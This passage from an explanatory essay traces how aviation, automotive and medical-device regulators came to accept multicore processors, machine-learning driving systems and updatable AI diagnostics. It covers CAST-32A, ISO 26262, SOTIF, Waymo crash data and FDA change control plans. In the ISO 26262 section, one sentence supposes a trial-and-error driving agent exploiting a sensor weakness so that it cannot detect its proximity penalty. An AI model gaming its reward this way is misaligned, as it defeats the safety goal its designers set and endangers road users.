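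A worst-case execution time that engineers established on a single core is no longer reliable when other cores share the memory, because their analysis assumed that nothing else was using it. Software on one core can also affect software on another even if the two exchange no data. For example, an update to a maintenance program could slow down the flight display.

In *Avionics Multicore Processors Require Multicore Interference Mitigation*, Jaenicke (2020) says worst-case execution time could increase 8 to 13 times. The article is sponsored and promotes an operating system that limits interference, so the range probably reflects unfavourable cases. Even an eightfold increase would be far too much for most schedules. The urgent task in the Ravenscar example, which takes two milliseconds and runs every ten, would then take 16 milliseconds.

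### From project files to general guidance

People in the industry sometimes describe the early situation as effectively a ban. AFuzion's *CAST-32A and AC 20-193 for Avionics Multi-Core Processing* states that when the guidance appeared, the FAA and EASA had no way to give certification credit for critical software on multicore processors. The authorities gave a different account in *Multi-core Processors* (2016), a position paper usually known as CAST-32A. It came from CAST, a team of software specialists from aviation authorities in the Americas, Europe and Asia. The paper explains that DO-178B and DO-178C dealt only with single-core processors because they predate the use of multicore processors in civil aircraft. CAST describes the paper as a way to communicate approaches that authorities had already accepted on individual projects.

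Developers at first switched off all cores but one. CAST allowed this under the ordinary guidance if the developer could show that the inactive cores did not interfere with the active one. According to Volosincu's *Field updates from Wind River and Collins Aerospace*, companies certified their first multicore chips this way because the systems were complex and the authorities had given no clear guidance. Like allocating memory only at start-up, this approach used a restricted subset of the technology. The developer got a chip that was still in production but none of the extra computing power. Switching on another core later would require a new set of software and hardware documents.

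Meanwhile, authorities studied what would happen with more cores running. In 2012 Thales completed MULCORS, a study for EASA. According to Lynx, which sells avionics software, the study drew attention to how hard it was to find out what happened inside a processor. Chip makers treat the details as proprietary, and they design most chips for fast average performance rather than a guaranteed worst case.

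CAST published its first paper on multicore processors, CAST-32, in 2014. It accepted processors with at most two active cores, as Embedded Computing Design's *Multi-Core Ready to Become Airborne* explains. CAST-32A removed that limit in November 2016, but it was not official policy, so authorities had to apply it project by project. EASA did this through a standard certification review item whenever a design had two or more active cores, according to Aviation Today's *EASA and FAA to issue further guidance on multicore certification this year* (2020).

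EASA later issued formal guidance in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), the first general means of compliance. The FAA followed on 8 January 2024 with AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors*. Neither document is mandatory, and Rapita Systems, which sells timing analysis tools, considers them technically equivalent.

### What an applicant has to show

Under the FAA circular, a developer first identifies the chip, the active cores, the software on each one and the settings that affect timing. The developer then has to find every interference channel, which is any property of the platform that could let one program disturb another. The search has to cover shared memory, caches, shared devices and the chip's internal connections. For each channel that could affect the software in its final configuration, the developer has to choose a remedy and verify that it works.

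One remedy is to limit how much each core can use a shared resource. In the example above, suppose the operating system reserves part of the cache for the task, so that the task needs only its original 10,000 reads. The operating system also stops each of the three other cores after 5,000 reads while the task is running. Those cores can then delay the task by at most 15,000 × 100 nanoseconds, or 1.5 milliseconds. The task's worst-case time is 3.5 milliseconds, whatever programs the other cores run.

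The developer must also show that the combined demand for memory and connections never exceeds what the chip can supply, even in the worst case. This is the multicore version of showing that the heap will not run out. An overloaded connection can slow programs down, and on some chips it also affects the transactions themselves.

How much testing remains depends on whether the platform has robust partitioning. This means no program can corrupt another's data, use more than its share of a resource or take more than its allotted time, however busy the other cores are. A developer who has verified all this may test each program and measure its worst-case time separately. Otherwise, the developer has to use the actual chip, with all the other software running, to test any program still open to interference. The FAA prefers the real chip to a simulation because a simulation is unlikely to reproduce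 the chip's hidden mechanisms accurately.

The developer must also plan for failures of the processor itself, and may use an independent "safety net", a form of runtime monitor, to detect and contain them. Lower assurance levels have fewer requirements. At level C, a developer whose programs do not need robust partitioning may skip the interference analysis but must then test all the software together. The circular does not apply if everything on the chip is level D or E.

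The guidance still does not cover dynamic allocation, in which the operating system moves programs between cores while they are running, or simultaneous multithreading, which makes one physical core behave like two. A developer may propose either feature but has to explain how the software will remain deterministic. CAST-32A directed applicants who wanted dynamic allocation to contact their authority. The FAA circular also suggests an acceptable form, in which the system switches only between arrangements that the developer has approved beforehand.

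### The first systems with several active cores

In March 2021 Transport Canada approved the PU-3000, a flight computer from CMC Electronics of Montreal. Aviation Today (2021) reported that it was the first multicore avionics computer certified to level A, and that L3Harris had bought it to replace older equipment on a large jet. Green Hills Software's *CMC Electronics* names the PU-3000 and CMC's MFD-3068 cockpit display as the first two multicore systems certified under DO-178C and CAST-32A. Green Hills supplied the operating system for both and had spent 80 staff-years on its partitioning.

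CMC had started exploring multicore computers in 2012. For its first approval, it ran only the operating system and some of its own services, such as health monitoring, across several cores. It could control the interference among these services because it had written or configured them all. The company saw the project as a way to gain experience and show the technology to the authorities before spreading customers' applications across the cores.

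Collins Aerospace had a more ambitious design, which kept every core active and could run programs from level A to level E on the same chip. In September 2024 its parent company, RTX (2024), announced the first FAA approval of a "fully enabled" multicore processor, in a cockpit display that it said had 75% more capability than one with a traditional single-core processor. CMC's and Collins's claims to be first can both be true if "fully enabled" means that all the cores run applications. A second core running at full speed would add more than 75%, so keeping the programs apart probably uses some of the chip's capacity.

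### Costly delay or time to learn

The length of the delay depends on the starting date. In the table, general availability begins with the first object-oriented language and the first dual-core processors for ordinary PCs.

| | Object-oriented software and its dynamic memory | Multicore processors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generally available | about 1966 | 2005 |
| First dedicated aviation work | 2000 | 2012 |
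| First joint text | DO-332, 2011 | CAST-32, 2014 |
| Formal acceptance | 2013 | 2022 (EASA), 2024 (FAA) |
| Years from availability to acceptance | about 47 | 17 and 19 |
| Years from first aviation work to acceptance | 13 | 10 and 12 |

The 47 years overstate the regulatory delay. Hardly anyone wanted to use object-oriented languages in aircraft in the 1960s, and garbage collectors with predictable timing came much later. Measured from the start of serious work in aviation, the two cases took about the same time.

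Because of the delay, companies duplicated each other's arguments about object-oriented software, and buyers of multicore chips paid for cores they could not use. The time was probably not needed to discover the hazards of dynamic memory, since engineers already knew about fragmentation, exhaustion and unpredictable timing when RTCA published DO-178B in 1992. The committee spent much of the time after 2005 on internal disagreement. But the low demand after 2013 suggests that earlier acceptance would have changed little.

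The evidence of learning is stronger for multicore processors. An appendix to CAST-32A traces its ten objectives back to 24 earlier ones from project files and the first paper. CAST merged most of these, dropped one and left two others to existing processes. Within two years it also removed its limit of two active cores. These changes suggest that the authorities were learning from actual projects. Meeting the objectives was also technically difficult. Agirre, Abella and colleagues (2017) examined this difficulty for commercially available chips in *On the tailoring of CAST-32A certification guidance to real COTS multicore architectures*. Two years later, Andersson and colleagues found that current methods still could not isolate programs from delays caused by shared hardware.

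The last delay, after 2016, is harder to justify as time spent learning, because the formal guidance kept nearly all of CAST-32A's objectives. But it probably did less harm than you would expect from its length, since CMC obtained a level A approval in 2021 with only that position paper to follow. Companies could proceed once the authorities had told them what evidence to provide, even though the paper had no official status.

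Waiting is not enough for the industry and regulators to understand a new technology. Intel began selling processors with simultaneous multithreading in 2002. In 2024 the FAA still offered no guidance on the feature, saying that neither the industry nor the authorities had enough knowledge and experience of it.

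## 2011–2026: driverless cars, new safety guidance and exemptions

Makers of aircraft computers had to wait for the authorities to say what evidence they would accept for multicore processors, but a carmaker in the United States can sell a new model without prior approval. The company itself certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can order a recall later if the car does not. Those standards deal mostly with equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, so a maker needed no federal approval to let a neural network drive. In Europe, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it.

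Engineers on both continents also use ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508. ISO first published it in 2011, and it was poorly suited to machine learning. US law does not require companies to follow it, but those that want to show they took safety seriously usually do.

### What ISO 26262 takes for granted

The standard grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. For each level, its tables mark a method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. The tables have no "not recommended" mark like the one for AI in IEC 61508.

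*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) traces the difficulty to two assumptions. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". But a driver may trust an automated steering system so much that they stop watching the road, and the car can then crash without any malfunction. Some stranger failures do fit the definition. A car that learns by trial and error, with a penalty for driving too close to others, might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it cannot detect how close it is. The cause is a badly designed penalty, which engineers can treat like any other fault.

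ISO 26262 also assumes that engineers can fully specify what a component should do and then check each stage of the work against the specification. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. Developers use a set of training pictures instead, which is always incomplete. Salay and colleagues suspected that this was unavoidable, because people also learn such categories partly from examples. They suggested partial specifications where possible. For instance, a program could reject any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall, which would remove some false alarms but not find a pedestrian the network had missed.

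The standard's software part lists 75 techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture. Salay and colleagues sorted the 34 by whether a developer could use them on a trained network.

| Usable on a neural network? | Example | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, as it stands | Testing values at the edge of the allowed range | It needs only inputs and outputs |
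| After adaptation | A walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together | People cannot read weights as they read code |
| No | A rule against using one variable name for several purposes | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to it |

About 40% of the techniques, or roughly 14 of the 34, fell into the last group. Skipping a rule about variable names does a network no harm, but the rule exists to help people understand the code and find mistakes, and the network's developer has to achieve that in some other way. The highly recommended techniques that did carry over applied mostly at the lower ASILs, so they gave least help where a failure would be most dangerous. Salay and colleagues proposed stating the purpose of each technique instead of its details.

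They also advised against "end-to-end" driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate parts for an assessor to examine, and its internal structure can change arbitrarily each time the developers retrain it. Tesla and the British company Wayve have since built driving systems on this principle.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki reviewed each requirement in the software part of the standard and proposed additions where they found gaps. They still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "in its infancy". The standard's second edition, published later that year, still defined hazards in terms of malfunctions, and ISO covered hazards that arise without a malfunction in a separate document.

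### A pedestrian the camera gets wrong

That document was ISO/PAS 21448 (2019), a preliminary specification aimed mainly at driver assistance. It became a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022 and now covers every level of automation. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which means avoiding harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation.

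Suppose a car is driving itself through a city at 50 kilometres an hour, using a neural network to label the objects in its camera images. A man crosses the street carrying a door, which hides his upper body. The camera works and the software runs as built, but the network labels the man a road sign, and the car does not brake for signs. With half a second to react and braking of seven metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If the network recognises the man only when he is 15 metres away, the car will hit him at about 32 kilometres an hour.

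ISO 26262 is of little use here because nothing has malfunctioned. In SOTIF terms, the network's overreliance on seeing a whole human outline is a functional insufficiency, as an omission in the specification would also be. The door is the triggering condition, the feature of the situation that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

A developer who follows ISO 21448 first describes what the system should do and its operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer declares it fit to operate. The developer then lists the hazards, such as failing to brake for a person, and judges how serious each one is and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. Next, the developer looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could lead to each hazard.

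If the risk is too high, the design has to change. The car could use a laser scanner to brake for any solid object in its path, whatever label the network gives it. The developer could also train the network on more pictures of people carrying things, or exclude busy streets from the operational design domain.

The standard divides all possible scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
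| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: an ordinary pedestrian, whom the car detects in time | Area 2: the man with the door, after somebody has thought of him |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd situation that nobody has considered but the car would handle | Area 3: the man with the door, before anybody has thought of him |

Discovering the problem moves the case of the man with the door from area 3 to area 2. If the redesigned car then passes tests with doors, ladders and mattresses, at various distances and in different light, the case moves to area 1. The developer aims to make areas 2 and 3 small enough.

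Area 3 is much harder to deal with, because nobody can write a test for a scenario they have not thought of. Developers look for such scenarios by driving long distances and randomly varying simulated traffic. They can also estimate how often the remaining ones occur. If a car covers a million kilometres without meeting a new hazardous scenario, the developer can be 95% confident that such scenarios occur fewer than about three times per million kilometres, provided the test roads resemble the ones the car will use.

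To justify releasing the car, the developer argues that the remaining risk from both areas is below a limit chosen beforehand, such as the rate of serious crashes among human drivers. Monitoring continues after release, and a near miss with somebody carrying a mattress would lead the developer to reopen the analysis. SOTIF accommodated machine learning by allowing for components that are sometimes wrong, provided the whole vehicle is still safe enough. The amount of driving needed to show this is a statistical question.

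### Miles needed and miles driven

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles of testing it would take to show that a driverless car is at least as safe as the US average in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The method is the same as for the billion flight hours, but the target is less demanding. For 95% confidence, the car must drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is roughly three divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

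Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far longer. All the figures below are miles, at 95% confidence.

| What the tester wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

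The benchmark set by human drivers also changes over time. The US death rate had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before release. They called for regulation that starts with pilot projects and changes as evidence comes in.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo had all used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters for cars that are much safer than human drivers. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's Gaussian formula gives about 177 million miles, which is too low, because even a car with no deaths would have to drive 275 million. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without that distribution.

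The figure of 275 million miles also depends on the assumption that testers know nothing about the car beforehand. A researcher who had co-written a reply to Kalra and Paddock called this unrealistic in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list of safety engineers. The researcher argued that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in it, and that the test miles add to that confidence.

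Suppose, as a simplified example, that a car has either half or twice the human death rate, and earlier evidence makes engineers 90% sure that it is the safer kind. After 100 million miles without a death, they can be 98% sure. If they had started at 50%, they would be only 84% sure after the same miles. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to justify the initial estimate of 90%.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo's mileage is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if nobody died, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. The company says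 it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference from human drivers in fatal crashes.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar streets (about 180 instead of 1,020) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The reduction is largest at junctions, where there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles instead of an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

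A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, points the same way. Robotaxi companies have to report even scrapes, which human drivers often don't report, so the institute counted only crashes serious enough for a police report. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports this as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

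Both sets of results show an improvement over human drivers in San Francisco, but the size of the improvement differs. By Waymo's own count, San Francisco is its best city, with 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In the institute's study it was the worst of three, with a reduction of 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The estimates depend on the method, because the studies count different kinds of crash and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

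Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and none of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, so there is nobody in the car to injure on those miles. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag went off, which do not depend on passengers, also fell by 82%.

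The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. A new version could be worse than the old ones, and crash statistics would take a long time to reveal this. Waymo therefore assesses each release before it goes into service and later uses the crash data to check those assessments. Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could collect this much evidence before release. Waymo collected it by carrying passengers, which US law allowed.

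### What to argue and how to establish it

Since developers cannot rely on mileage before release, they need another way to argue that a car is safe. In 2020 UL, a US safety-testing organisation, published UL 4600 to guide that argument. A developer who follows it writes a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the British Ministry of Defence had asked its suppliers for, and an independent assessor checks it. UL 4600 adds long lists of subjects that the argument must cover, from unusual road users to maintenance, so that developers do not forget them. It does not set a minimum standard for how well the car must drive.

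ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI components in a vehicle, whereas TR 5469 covers AI in every industry. In the example of the man with the door, the developer would start from the goal of not hitting people and work out how early and how reliably the network has to detect them. The developer would then specify what the training and test data must contain, including people carrying large objects, check that the data meet the specification, and plan how to spot errors in service. ISO/PAS 8800 does not define an acceptable error rate.

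In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) had already complained that UL 4600 covered "What to argue, but not the How". Braband works for Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They were judging a 2019 draft, but the published standard took the same approach. They also knew of no complete published safety argument for any application of AI.

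They proposed treating a trained network as a statistical model and giving it part of the failure rate allowed for a safety function. For instance, if a braking function may fail dangerously once in ten million hours, the hardware and the network might each get half of that allowance. The developer would then have to calculate the network's error rate and show that it stays within the network's share.

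They illustrated the calculation with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. Suppose the measurements for "left" objects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, those for "right" objects follow one with mean 6 and the same standard deviation, and the system draws the line at 3. It misclassifies about 1.3 objects in a thousand. If the training sample was slightly unrepresentative and the true standard deviation is 1.2, the error rate is 6.2 in a thousand, almost five times as high. Even this simple calculation depends on knowing the shape of the curves, and nobody knows the shape of the distribution for the millions of measurements in a camera image.

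Braband and Schäbe's criticism of UL 4600 is accurate, but the standard's draft preface says that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle". A fixed method written in 2020 might also have soon been out of date. It is still unclear how a developer can know that an argument is good enough, a problem suppliers also faced under the Ministry of Defence's goal-based standard.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to provide evidence about deaths, so the company also uses simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful, but they come from Waymo itself and cover only one town.

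### Steering wheels, mirrors and brake pedals

Waymo did not need a federal exemption for its robotaxis because it adds sensors and computers to cars that still have steering wheels. Removing the controls was harder because federal standards were written for cars with human drivers. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control, so a maker cannot certify that a car without a pedal complies, however well its software drives.

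US law lets NHTSA exempt up to 2,500 of a manufacturer's vehicles a year from safety standards if they are as safe overall as vehicles that comply. NHTSA granted the first exemption for a driverless vehicle to Nuro in February 2020, allowing its small delivery vehicle, which carried no people, to go without mirrors or a conventional windscreen. In March 2022 the agency changed its rules on protecting occupants in a crash to cover vehicles without a driver's seat or steering wheel. This removed one group of obstacles for all manufacturers, but the standards on brakes, mirrors and other controls remained.

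Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a robotaxi with two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox at first certified the vehicle itself, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it complied with safety standards. In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and gave Zoox an exemption that let it demonstrate the vehicle but not charge passengers.

On 29 July 2026, NHTSA gave Zoox permission to charge for rides in its robotaxis, which have no steering wheel. Popa (2026), in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, reports that the exemption is capped at 2,500 cars a year. It lasts two years, and Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, according to Roy (2026), in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. NHTSA found the vehicle as safe as one that meets the standards it waived.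 Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said it still wanted to make sure the automated driving system "will operate appropriately". Zoox must report crashes and cases in which a vehicle stops where it should not, and NHTSA will adjust the conditions in response.

These conditions resemble the adaptive regulation that Kalra and Paddock had recommended. The cap limits the harm if the vehicle turns out to be worse than expected, but still allows enough driving to produce useful evidence. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 2,500 would cover 275 million miles in just over two years. Oddly, though, removing the steering wheel is what triggers this supervision. A company that put the same driving software into an ordinary car would not have to apply for an exemption.

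In 2025 NHTSA announced plans to amend more of its standards for vehicles without drivers, including those on gear selection, windscreen wipers and lights. Brake pedals may eventually become optional too, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Once a general rule fits these vehicles, their makers can certify them without an exemption and will no longer face the cap and special reporting duties that come with one.

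### Type approval and the UN regulation

Under type approval, a maker must get an authority's approval before selling the first car. European countries, Japan and many others base their approvals on regulations from the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva. If the forum has no regulation for a new function, a maker may have no ordinary way to get it approved, even if no rule forbids it.

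The forum at first allowed one narrow function at a time. In 2020 it adopted a regulation for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's attention, initially at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The European Union added its own rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022 and initially limited approvals to small series, which for passenger cars meant 1,500 of each type a year. Like the American exemptions, these rules allowed only a limited number of vehicles onto the road.

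The forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (Global Issues, 2026). *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the regulation together.

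The regulation requires a manufacturer to have audited safety management throughout the vehicle's life, carry out credible testing and present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also fit the vehicles with a data recorder, monitor them in service and report on them. These requirements appear in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), an interview with François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles. They resemble the approach of ISO 21448 and UL 4600, and approval authorities must still decide how to judge the evidence, a question Braband and Schäbe raised.

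Guichard said the regulation would "break that deadlock" after a decade of failed predictions of widespread automated driving. The claim is more convincing for countries with type approval than for the United States, where Waymo had driven 271 million miles by the month of the vote. Lack of permission was also only part of the reason for the delay. In 2016, there was still too little evidence about injuries involving Google's cars, even on roads where they were already allowed to drive.

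Countries that vote for a global technical regulation undertake to start bringing it into their own law, and they can enforce it through type approval or self-certification. The regulation alone does not put any vehicle on the road. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, including rules on training and informing users to prevent misuse of the systems.

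## 2019–2026: medical devices and changes approved in advance

Waymo decides for itself when a new version of its driving software is ready for the road, but a company that sells diagnostic software in the United States often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to release a comparable update. US medical-device law did not exclude neural networks, and the FDA approved one in the 1990s, but makers ran into trouble when they wanted to change them.

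The early network was part of PAPNET, which looked for abnormal cells in Pap smears, the samples used to screen for cervical cancer. The FDA approved PAPNET on 8 November 1995, less than 14 months after receiving the application, according to agency records. PAPNET picked out the 128 most abnormal-looking cells on each smear and enlarged them for a person to check. In a test of 1,247 smears, it caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones, or 97%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*.

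The approval covered smears that conventional screening had already found negative, according to BioCentury's *Neuromedical Systems Inc. regulatory update* (1995). PAPNET could therefore be used to find cancers that screeners had missed, but not to overturn their positive findings. *Rescreening Pap smears ineffective, study says* describes a later dispute over whether the extra check was worth what patients paid for it.

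PAPNET went through premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices, in which the maker must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most AI devices now take a lighter route called 510(k), after a section of the law. Their makers show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but do not need the strictest review.

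A maker on the 510(k) route needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a network can change its answer for any patient, so makers usually sold "locked" algorithms, whose weights they did not change after authorisation. In practice this was a frozen-version requirement, although no rule banned changes outright.

Locking an algorithm also has risks. An airliner's aerodynamics stay much the same for decades, but a hospital may buy new scanners or start treating different patients. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, point out that such changes gradually make a static model less accurate.

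### From a discussion paper to a statute

In April 2019 the FDA suggested that a device maker could describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). If the agency authorised the plan along with the device, the maker could carry out those changes without applying again.

As with multicore processors, regulators decided on individual products before the general rules came. The FDA authorised the first devices with such plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the agency explicit power to do so on 29 December 2022. According to an FDA webinar, the new section of the law, 515C, applies to every type of device, so a maker could also use a plan for a device without AI.

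The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. The current text is a version the agency reissued under the same title in August 2025.

Although the guidance is not binding, a maker must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. If a maker cannot resolve problems the FDA finds in a proposed plan, the agency may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

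### The three parts of a plan

Suppose a program flags chest X-rays that seem to show a misplaced feeding tube, so that a radiologist looks at those first. (FDA gives a similar example, without numbers.) The authorised version catches 80% of misplaced tubes and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other X-rays. The maker wants to retrain it on new images.

The plan begins with a description of modifications, in which the maker states that it will retrain the network on X-rays from the same patient population to catch more misplaced tubes. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also has to say how often it expects to update the program, whether a person or the software will install each update, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

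The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect and label data, retrain the network, test the result and release the update. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from other hospitals. In this example, the maker sets aside 500 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 1,000 without. It promises to release a new version only if the entire 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is above 80% and the entire interval for the false-alarm rate is below 12%.

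In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. For instance, retraining mostly on images of adults might make the program worse for children.

The maker later produces two retrained versions.

| | Misplaced tubes caught, of 500 | False alarms, of 1,000 | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 2 | 430, or 86% (interval 83.0% to 89.0%) | 95, or 9.5% (interval 7.7% to 11.3%) | Release |
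| Version 3 | 450, or 90% (interval 87.4% to 92.6%) | 130, or 13% (interval 10.9% to 15.1%) | Do not release |

Version 3 catches more tubes than any earlier version, but the maker has to record the failure and leave version 2 in use. The maker cannot raise the 12% limit on its own, because a change to the plan generally needs a new application. It may repeat the test only if the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted image files. It could apply for separate authorisation of version 3 and argue that the extra detections justify the false alarms.

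A maker that tries enough versions on the same X-rays will eventually pass by luck. A version that is no better than the original has about a 2.5% chance of meeting the detection requirement. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions would meet it is about 40%. The FDA therefore asks makers how they will keep the test data from their developers.

### An update to a lung-scan classifier

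Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that doctors must distinguish from more than 200 others. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update, which added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung measurement is missing, the program uses the original network.

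The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required statistical tests to show that the new version detected more than 30% of patients with the disease and cleared more than 80% of those without it. The new version also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the original on either measure.

| | Original | Update |
| --- | --- | --- |
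| Patients with the disease whom it detected, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The detection rate rose by 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The update passed because the worst plausible loss was well within the ten-point limit. The interval includes zero, so the result does not show that the new version is better.

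A limit of ten points is fairly generous for a program that originally detected 41% of cases. If an update missed eight of the 34 patients whom the original found, nearly a quarter, the detection rate would fall by 9.6 points. That update would still have failed, because the confidence interval would have extended beyond ten points.

The FDA recommends comparing every new version with both the original and the latest modified version, because if each update had to match only the one before it, several small losses could add up to a large one.

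Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, and the published criteria did not require an improvement. IMVARIA had already tested the original version on these 300 patients. Using them again made the comparison fair, but a new group would have been a stronger check on the new version.

### Changes that need a new application

A plan can cover performance improvements, new sources of the same kind of input, and some changes in use, such as tuning a device for a group of patients it already serves. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA uses hypothetical devices to show where this limit lies.

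| Authorised device | A plan could cover | Needs a new application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm for intensive-care patients who become unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion analysis for doctors | More smartphones with good enough cameras | Images from heat-sensitive cameras, or a version for patients |
| Check for misplaced feeding tubes | Better detection, and more makes of X-ray machine | Detection of collapsed lungs |

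In the intensive-care example, the maker happens to discover after retraining that its software can predict instability. It cannot advertise this ability under the plan, because the plan has no test for it. Even a planned change can fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol. In another of the agency's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has to use a different reference standard from the one it had promised, so the maker must submit a new application.

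The guidance allows for continuous learning, in which the software changes its own model without a person's involvement. The agency says it will consider such plans and suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go. Marketed devices are still generally locked, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

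Getting reliable diagnoses to test against is probably one of the main difficulties. If a program learned from every patient, each new version would have to be tested against correct diagnoses, which the program usually cannot produce itself. For Fibresolve's 300 test patients, specialists from several fields agreed on each diagnosis, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of them. A company can do this for an update every year or two, but hardly every day, let alone 80 times a second, the rate at which NASA's F-15 controller adjusted its weights. Scheduled retraining is therefore realistic under a plan, while open-ended learning remains mostly theoretical.

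### Few devices have a plan

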